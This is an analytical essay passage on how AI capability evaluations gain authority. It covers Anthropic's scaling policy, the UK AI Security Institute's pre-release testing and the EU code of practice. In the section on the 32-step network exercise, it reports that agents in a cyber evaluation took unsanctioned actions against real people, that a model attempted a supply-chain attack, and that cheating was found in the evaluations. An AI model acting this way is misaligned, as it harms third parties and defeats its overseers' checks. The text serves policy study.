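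Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment. The person who led the rewrite replies, in a forum post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The impression was fair, given what the company had told the British government. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

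Competition explains most of this episode, as Anthropic itself says. Co-production helps explain a smaller part of it. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". American agencies had acted on equally disputed evidence about formaldehyde because statutes required them to act on risk. No such institution backed Anthropic's thresholds, so uncertain evidence could lead only Anthropic to act.

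### How tests acquire authority

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) tries to explain why governments give company tests so much weight. It starts from the technical standards that govern areas such as medical devices and food safety. A standard is an agreed way of doing something. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognised body usually approves it after a procedure meant to produce consensus. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting rules and requires a balance of interests. Engineers then use evaluations to check whether a product meets the standard.

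Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, evaluations come before standards and take their place. Companies and officials speak of evaluations as if they were neutral, expert and generally valid, qualities people associate with standards. But no procedure comparable to standard-setting has produced agreement on which evaluations suit which purpose, so a company can choose those that make it look good. Writing a test for election misinformation or child safety also starts to look like proof of expertise in elections or children. Authority passes from regulators to evaluations, and from specialists in a particular harm to specialists in AI.

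OpenAI's cyber levels support the argument about procedure. The company may have taken advice, but the people who run hospitals and power grids had no vote on what counts as Critical. A balanced standards committee might have given them one. The argument about rhetoric fits less well. OpenAI presented its February verdict as a precaution, not a neutral measurement, and Anthropic admits that evaluations cannot give decisive answers. Both companies kept their authority despite these admissions. That authority seems to come more from their control of the models, and from laws that refer to the developers' own thresholds, than from their frameworks' resemblance to standards.

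Abdu and Jacobs recommend agreeing on standards before conducting evaluations, through a procedure that represents the public. They do not regard consensus as a complete solution, because industry has often dominated standards bodies, and since about the 1980s small groups of firms have written standards among themselves to avoid long deliberation.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that evaluations are a way of changing future law, as lobbying is, which the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguishes from avoiding existing law. They find that developers describe the science of evaluation in two ways. In its framework, OpenAI calls its evaluations "science-backed" and says that they should indicate with high precision whether a model has reached a threshold. In policy debates, developers call the same science "nascent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of California's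 earlier bill SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". On this account, developers cite the science's rigour to justify relying on voluntary commitments, and its immaturity to justify postponing binding ones and funding more research, which in turn makes the voluntary commitments look more rigorous.

This is boundary work like Tyndall's. As in his case, both descriptions can be true, because a test may detect one ability well while the field as a whole is still immature. So Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools are ineffective or that the companies are insincere.

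Their examples show more about what companies argued than about what legislators did as a result. California and New York passed laws, which counts against the idea that frameworks simply prevent binding law. But both states chose to require developers to publish a framework, which is close to what the leading developers were already doing. The frameworks seem to have influenced the form of the law more than they prevented it.

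### The developers' reply

Developers answer that the science is still young. Anthropic had to abandon its prescribed tests within about a year, and the biology trial shows how much test results can differ from practical effects. If a legislature had written the 2023 tests into law, it would probably have been enforcing the wrong ones by 2025. Amodei told the US Senate that AI testing was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delay, but in the passage they quote, he asks for money for measurement so that auditing will work. That request is compatible with regulating soon.

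The immaturity of the science is a good argument against fixing a particular test in law, but a much weaker one for leaving the verdict to the developer. OpenAI restricted its models twice in 2026 while still unsure what they could do, so immature science did not stop it from deciding. A regulator could have applied the same rule and required safeguards until the developer showed they were unnecessary. The EPA was similarly cautious about formaldehyde. Someone has to choose which error to risk when the science is uncertain, but the uncertainty is no reason to give the developer that choice.

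Developers can also argue that they have the relevant knowledge, since many technical experts work in industry, as Abdu and Jacobs themselves observe. Like the case for hiring insiders, this argument supports giving developers a large part in designing and running tests, but not letting them decide how much risk counts as "meaningful" in the definition of a Critical model.

Outside review could correct part of this. Version 3.0 requires reviewers to be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic, and rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The rule addresses a weakness that Yew and Judge identified when they compared company-backed evaluation to credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their bonds. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a good deal from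 its public version, and in February 2026 none of Anthropic's models required it. Two months later, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. This moves some control away from the company's executives, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance and answers to no public authority.

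## The UK AI Security Institute: a state laboratory that depends on company access

The British government set out to create an evaluator that no developer had chosen or paid. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of its new taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher, who worked as the minister's policy adviser. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Hogarth reported in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

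In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and promised "publicly accountable evaluations". A year later, the AI Security Institute recalled that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government promised it another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This money pays for staff and computers, but companies still own the models the institute evaluates.

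### How a pre-release test proceeds

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their most advanced models before release, though no law required them to. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide this access for their latest models. Three days later, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies". He confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, but did not name the model or the company.

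According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), staff choose models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. Before they receive a model, they design the tests, measure how people or older models perform on them, and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims it might make. They call this preregistration. Its main purpose is to save time, since a company may be days from release, but it also makes the method harder to adjust once the results are known.

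Testing then proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out more of what the model can do. If the increase is large, specialists probe the model for several weeks, and the institute sometimes runs trials comparing people who use the model with people who use ordinary tools. In 2024 the institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

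To test a model well, the AI Security Institute says it needs a version that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also wants the developer's own test results. In 2024 it often got less than this. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that access usually meant prompting the model through a programming interface, without seeing its training data.

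The institute and the companies both keep information confidential. The institute gives each company and each test a code name and restricts information to named staff. It also asks developers to guarantee that they will not record its queries, and does not show them its full methods, because a company that knew the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

The institute reports its findings to the developer before release and publishes some of them. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute lists these evaluations among its early pre-release tests. The developer can use the findings to strengthen its safeguards or delay the model, but it can also release the model unchanged.

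The institute has no power to stop a model's release. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee they would respond to a warning from the institute or the security services. OpenAI's representative said that the company could halt training or release. Anthropic's said that it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing, which the company itself would judge. Both added that they cannot always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

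### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The institute's best-known result comes from an exercise in which an AI agent must attack a simulated computer network by completing 32 linked steps without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a later version did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version was better. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds 6 times could have a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, could appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

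Counting only complete attacks also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing the whole exercise is then

*p*³²

A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps would finish about 3 per cent of the time. At 96.3 per cent it would finish 30 per cent of the time, and at 98.4 per cent it would finish 60 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent may be able to retry them, but it shows why the institute recommends giving partial credit for unfinished attempts.

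Posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* suggest other reasons for caution. Agents achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so each score depends partly on a limit the testers chose. In July 2026 the institute also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. These problems do not overturn the main finding that a model could sometimes carry out the whole simulated attack unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

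The institute's tests of dangerous abilities can also create some of the risk they are meant to measure. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets victims through software they rely on.

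In May the institute reported that the length of the tasks models could complete in its "narrow cyber suite" was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Hacking has clear goals and quick feedback, which most other work lacks, so people who cite the trend as a measure of general AI progress are extrapolating from an unusually favourable case.

By November, the institute's directors had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said they "remain highly uncertain" about this belief, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

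Burnham had the letter published and read that passage to MPs, including the qualification. He was firmer in his own statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and called for an international agreement at the G20.

The directors reportedly based their argument on AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which a simulated network attack does not measure. The institute's tests had given it the standing to advise a prime minister, but its advice went well beyond the test results. The directors acknowledged this by stressing their uncertainty, but people are likely to take a forecast from a government laboratory more seriously than the same forecast from a campaigner.

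### Can anyone test a model's safety apart from its use?

The Ada Lovelace Institute questions whether such tests measure safety. Its researchers interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations, as well as experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. They concluded that testers cannot assess a model's safety in isolation. A regulator can weigh a cancer drug's benefits against its side effects because it knows who will take the drug and for what illness. A general-purpose model has no single use, so testing it reveals little about an app built on it, or about how people will behave when they rely on that app.

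A company could also submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, and small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safeguards. Developers can train a model on the test questions. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes a later report by the institute, based on interviews and a review of published research, which again found that evaluations alone cannot establish whether products are safe.

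The AI Security Institute accepts much of this. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a model as safe, and that automated tests alone cannot support strong claims. Hogarth agreed that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" and would come from its deployment in a particular context. The institute describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses. It can be used to check a company's claims and give a government early warning.

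The criticism is most persuasive for ordinary products, such as a chatbot that advises benefit claimants. Nobody can learn whether the chatbot treats claimants well without studying them and their caseworkers. The criticism applies less to hacking, because the attacker chooses the context and officials need to know the most a determined user could make the model do. Even then, the damage depends on the target's defences, so the 32-step exercise can show that a model has an ability, but not how many real networks it would breach.

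The two institutes disagree more about what should follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is meaningful only when a public body can block a release. This overstates the case, because even without that power, testing can help developers fix weaknesses and governments prepare their own defences. But a voluntary system works only while the developer wants to know the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore also proposed legal access to models and training data, and joint testing with the regulators of particular sectors. The AI Security Institute's own programme has focused more on models themselves than on their use in places such as hospitals or benefit offices, although it now has a research area on society's resilience to AI.

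### Safety, security and science

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Critics saw the change as a retreat from addressing everyday harms. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the technology site The Register, which joked that people could now enjoy biased and racist AI as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

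The institute's work changed less than its name. In October 2024 its priorities were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomous systems, and effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs. Bias was not among them, so most of the narrowing that critics noticed had happened before the renaming. In 2026 the institute still studied all these subjects. It had also built up research on alignment and on controlling models that do not behave as intended, which are among the oldest concerns of the AI safety field. In February it announced 60 alignment projects under a £27 million programme. Since the renaming it has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter their users.

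In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as part of the Trump administration's wider change of policy. It too continued to test models. By May 2026 it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. By February 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members were still comparing testing methods.

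These changes are boundary work, although governments rather than scientists did most of it. "Security" places the British institute in a field where few people dispute the state's authority, and away from arguments about bias and free speech. "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" presents the network's work as technical, which suits governments that disagree about how far to restrain AI. Politicians' wish to advertise their priorities explains the timing of the name changes, but not why three bodies kept much the same work under three different descriptions, each of which made the work easier to defend.

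The "security" label may still affect how widely the institute's work is shared. The institute's founders said they would make its work available to the world because everyone benefits from safety research, but states usually keep security information from each other. In September 2026 the White House gave a security reason for keeping new models from the British institute.

### Whom the institute answers to

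On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). A senior official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

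The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal and in October announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a win for Burnham. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the arrangement still rested on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan conceding that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any outcome would last.

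The episode helps to settle whether the institute is a boundary organization in Guston's sense. It meets two of his three conditions. First, developers use its findings to improve their safeguards, and ministers use them to make policy. Second, its staff and advisers come from both industry and government. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and its advisory board has included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

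The institute fails the third condition, separate accountability to each side. It is part of a government department, so ministers fund it and can ask it to publish a letter, and MPs can question its director. Outside scientists can criticise its papers but have no comparable power over it. Developers have bargaining power because they can refuse to hand over a model, but they are not principals who have delegated a task to the institute and depend on the result. Anthropic, for example, did not need the institute's results to launch Mythos 5.1.

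The institute is better described as a government laboratory that depends on companies for access to what it studies than as simply a contractor, because the British government objected when it lost access and won it back. Guston's model of two principals also leaves out the actor that mattered most in September, a foreign government with influence over the companies.

The dependence on companies may deepen, as OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for the British government's biosecurity programme, which includes a new state laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

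MPs have begun to ask for firmer safeguards. The chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models and of a power to stop development. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept and the institute would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator could then pause training or prohibit a release, according to the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

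This would give the institute's findings legal consequences without making the testers responsible for enforcement. It would also revive the American distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and face the same difficulty. The AI Security Institute already says that it works to "shape global policymaking", which goes beyond supplying evidence. In 2024 it planned to define in advance which test results would place a model above a capability threshold. If it set the threshold for the network exercise at three completed attacks in ten rather than six, it would be making part of the ministers' decision about acceptable risk.

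## The EU code of practice: drafting the rules with the regulated

No British law obliges a developer to hand over a model for testing, but the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties. Article 55 sets out testing and safety duties for providers (roughly, developers that put a model on the European market) whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that models above the compute threshold pose this risk. Legislators left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which is meant to serve until formal European standards exist.

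The code is the closest parallel in AI to the American disputes over chemicals. Its drafters had a legal deadline to turn unsettled science into something a regulator could use, while companies and campaigners commented on every draft. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

### Who drafted the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine, chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance.

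Five of the nine people leading the three risk groups had helped build the institutions and categories of frontier AI governance. The biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show that Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the British institute and that Alexander Zacherl, formerly of DeepMind, helped build its research team. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the international scientific report that Bengio chairs, and Markus Anderljung was lead author of the 2023 paper that defined frontier AI. None of the 13 biographies mentions a current job at a developer, so the group was independent of the companies in the ordinary sense, but it was less independent of the safety field's view of the dangers, although Marta Ziosi, for one, had studied algorithmic bias.

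Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. By the end, the European Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text.

Developers also had separate meetings with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. European Commission officials justified these meetings in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. By March 2025, the timetable in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed a fourth round. The chairs announced plans for additional workshops with civil society groups and with companies that build products on other firms' models only when they released the third draft.

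### Which risks every developer must assess

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six systemic risks that every signatory would have to consider. Five were familiar from the safety field: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, the automation of AI research, and large-scale manipulation. The sixth was large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs asked for advice on how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images made without consent.

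In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with other risks to fundamental rights and the abusive images. Developers could then choose whether to assess these risks. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology and 15 other organisations and individuals, attacked the change. The signatories pointed out that outside assessors would also examine only the risks that the developer had selected.

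The campaigners answered three arguments for the new list. The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The campaigners replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse material. The chairs' argument was mainly practical, and it made the limits of what companies already did a reason to require less of them in the code.

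The second argument was technical. Risks to rights supposedly show up more clearly in a finished product than in the underlying model, so the product's maker should deal with them. The argument has some force, because whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the AI Act has separate rules for such tools. But Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that most of those rules will not apply until December 2027. The damage a hacker can do with a model also depends on the software around it, and the chairs had asked developers to test models as parts of larger systems. The argument supports sharing responsibility between developers and product makers, but it does not justify requiring developers to assess hacking risks while leaving the assessment of discrimination risks optional.

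The third argument was legal. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker systems can also discriminate, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow and cited a recital in which legislators named harmful bias and discrimination. A recital helps lawyers interpret a statute but does not create duties by itself. Each side could therefore find support in the Act, which left the drafters with a choice.

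Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected. They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text legislators had agreed, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Their complaint was openly political, since it concerned who had the authority to decide. The campaigners combined political and technical arguments. They cited an engineering consortium's catalogue of hazards to show that developers could identify such risks in a model. They also cited the international report, chaired by Bengio himself, which counted biased outputs among the established harms.

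This was a contest over a boundary in Gieryn's sense. Experts can settle the list if it follows from what advanced models can do, but it belongs to elected legislators if it is a choice about which harms matter most. The dispute did not simply set industry against its critics. The model-sharing company Hugging Face had objected since the first draft to the risks the chairs selected, and wanted companies to be free to focus on more immediate concerns.

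The final text was a partial compromise. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider a wider range of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and judge which are systemic for their models. Developers therefore have to consider discrimination again, but they decide whether it needs a full assessment. The co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the result as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

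The wish to get companies to sign explains much of this history. The campaigners feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Co-production helps explain why companies found these risks easy to accept in the Code. Several companies had been writing capability thresholds for weapons and hacking since 2023 and had hired staff to test for them. They had no comparable thresholds for discrimination, so adding it to the Code would have required new methods and probably different experts.

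### "State of the art" as a legal measure

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". European law often refers to the "state of the art", for example in its rules on protecting personal data, so that legislators don't have to name a technique that will soon be obsolete. In an older industry, a regulator can find the state of the art in published standards and independent laboratories. When the chairs began drafting the code, frontier AI had no agreed protocols, and few people outside the developers had tested its models in depth.

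The chairs therefore had to borrow from existing commitments and practice. The first draft required each developer to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" with tiers of severity, including one for risks that would be intolerable without safeguards. Companies had promised much the same at the Seoul summit six months earlier. The chairs did not define the tiers, but asked readers whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming". They also called for "best-in-class" evaluations, a standard that compares a developer's tests with those of others rather than with a fixed definition of adequate testing.

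A developer that lags behind can fail a measure of this kind, but the leading developers are much less likely to, because their own practice largely defines it. If they all switched to a less demanding test, the legal measure could weaken too. American regulators were less exposed to this problem in the formaldehyde dispute. The EPA could call the industry's tissue-dose model premature because it already had its own standard method to use instead.

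The standard can also rise. Once one company has shown that a test is feasible, its rivals can hardly claim otherwise, and state laboratories such as the British institute can develop better tests than the companies use. Regulators can look to other industries too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check a risk, and compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The comparison works for management because any dangerous business needs someone to answer for its risks. But no other industry has a tested way of finding out whether a model will escape its operators' control, and on such questions developers' practice has the most influence.

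### The charge of privileged access

In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying documents that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). As the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

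The Commission had defended separate meetings with developers from the start. Officials said the chairs needed to hear directly from those who would have to carry out the code, and that everyone in the process would receive minutes. The chairs also promised to be as transparent as possible. Developers took part in the general sessions too. According to the AI Office's closing letter, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 18 working-group meetings and plenaries were open to all categories of participant.

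This is a reasonable defence of holding the meetings, but a weaker defence of how the Commission ran them. The minutes were only "high-level", and the discussions were held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. An outsider could learn that developers disliked a clause, but not which developer had asked for its removal. In American rule-making, by contrast, a company's objections normally go on the public record under its name.

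The critics have better evidence that access was unequal than that it affected the code. Meta's paper came before the third draft, in which the chairs also dropped the performance indicators they had begun to add. Nobody has publicly traced the change on discrimination to a particular company's request. By the chairs' own account, companies influenced the list through frameworks they had already made public.

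Jasanoff's rule that advisers do best when they negotiate early and repeatedly with interested parties only partly fits the code. The chairs consulted more widely than any of the American panels and produced a text that most leading developers and the Parliament's monitors accepted, but they negotiated more closely with one interested party than with the others.

### Who signed

The Commission first announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Signatories benefit because the Commission checks whether they follow the code instead of asking them to justify their own methods, and it promised to treat incomplete compliance during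 the first year as good faith. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so developers still help interpret it.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that the company said it supports AI safety. xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

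xAI had already drafted a risk framework of its own, which may have made the safety chapter the easiest to accept. But Meta had published one too and still refused, so familiarity with the method does not guarantee consent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal, and the Commission has been able to enforce it against every provider since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

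The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, who represents providers in dealings with the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

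A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request for information does not in itself establish a breach. The Commission had announced no penalties.

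The law has changed the developers' position even before the first penalty. Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause whenever its executives and board agreed, but if it left the code, it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks and satisfy the Commission that it had done so. A government that wants to see a company's evidence no longer has to rely on goodwill the way the British institute does.

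The law has done less to change who decides what is dangerous. A signatory still writes its own framework and defines its own tiers of risk, and the Commission checks them against a state of the art that comes largely from the same companies. The AI Office could reduce this dependence by running its own tests and rejecting a developer's judgment when the results differ. Outsiders can report suspected breaches through new complaint and whistleblower channels, but American unions and environmental groups had a stronger tool in the formaldehyde dispute, because they could ask a court to make a reluctant agency act.

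## The International AI Safety Report: separating evidence from policy

While Yoshua Bengio was helping to draft the EU's code, he was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no rules. It summarises what researchers know about the most capable AI systems and their risks, and leaves governments to decide what to do. The report's authority depends on this division, because governments that disagree about regulation can all accept a summary of the evidence as long as they believe it wasn't written to support a particular policy.

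### Who writes it and who advises

According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned it from Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

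For the 2026 edition, Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, directed a team of more than 30. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Three groups then commented on a consolidated draft: a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text. The panel gives only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses a particular policy.

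Governments interpret the panel's role differently. The first edition of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists a university professor as Brazil's nominee, a Sony employee as Japan's and a Commerce Department employee as the United States'. According to a UK government notice about the panel, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, members will promote the findings in their own countries. A nominee may therefore be promoting conclusions that the nominating government has never endorsed.

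Britain has a larger role than the other governments. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 staff for the 2026 edition. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent international home. The institute also evaluates AI systems itself, and the reliability of such evaluations is one of the subjects the report reviews.

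The rule against recommendations applies to the document, not to its contributors. Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nuria Oliver and Marietje Schaake all worked on both the report and the EU code. Oliver was Spain's nominee to the panel for the report's first edition, and Schaake was a senior adviser to both editions.

### Which governments backed each edition

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
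| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30, including the United States and China | 29, including China but not the United States |
| Organisations with a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Ministers who wrote forewords | France and the UK | India and the UK |
| Cut-off | Writing ended on 5 December 2024 | Evidence published before December 2025 |
| Risks covered | Those of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

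The two lists of countries are identical except for the United States. Backing the report means little more than nominating someone to the panel, since both editions carry a disclaimer separating their contents from governments' views.

When the second edition came out, Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the refusal may have had little to do with the report's contents. Even so, the report lost the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

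### Choosing which AI to cover

At Bletchley, governments asked for a report on "frontier AI". By February 2024 the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) referred to "advanced AI", and the first edition covered "general-purpose AI", which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio explained that this type had advanced particularly fast and researchers had studied its risks less.

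These are sensible reasons for limiting a literature review, but the limit also affects policy. It excludes software that only ranks job applicants or matches faces, though AI ethics researchers had documented the harms of such software for years. A minister who consults the report to learn what scientists consider dangerous about AI will not read about these systems.

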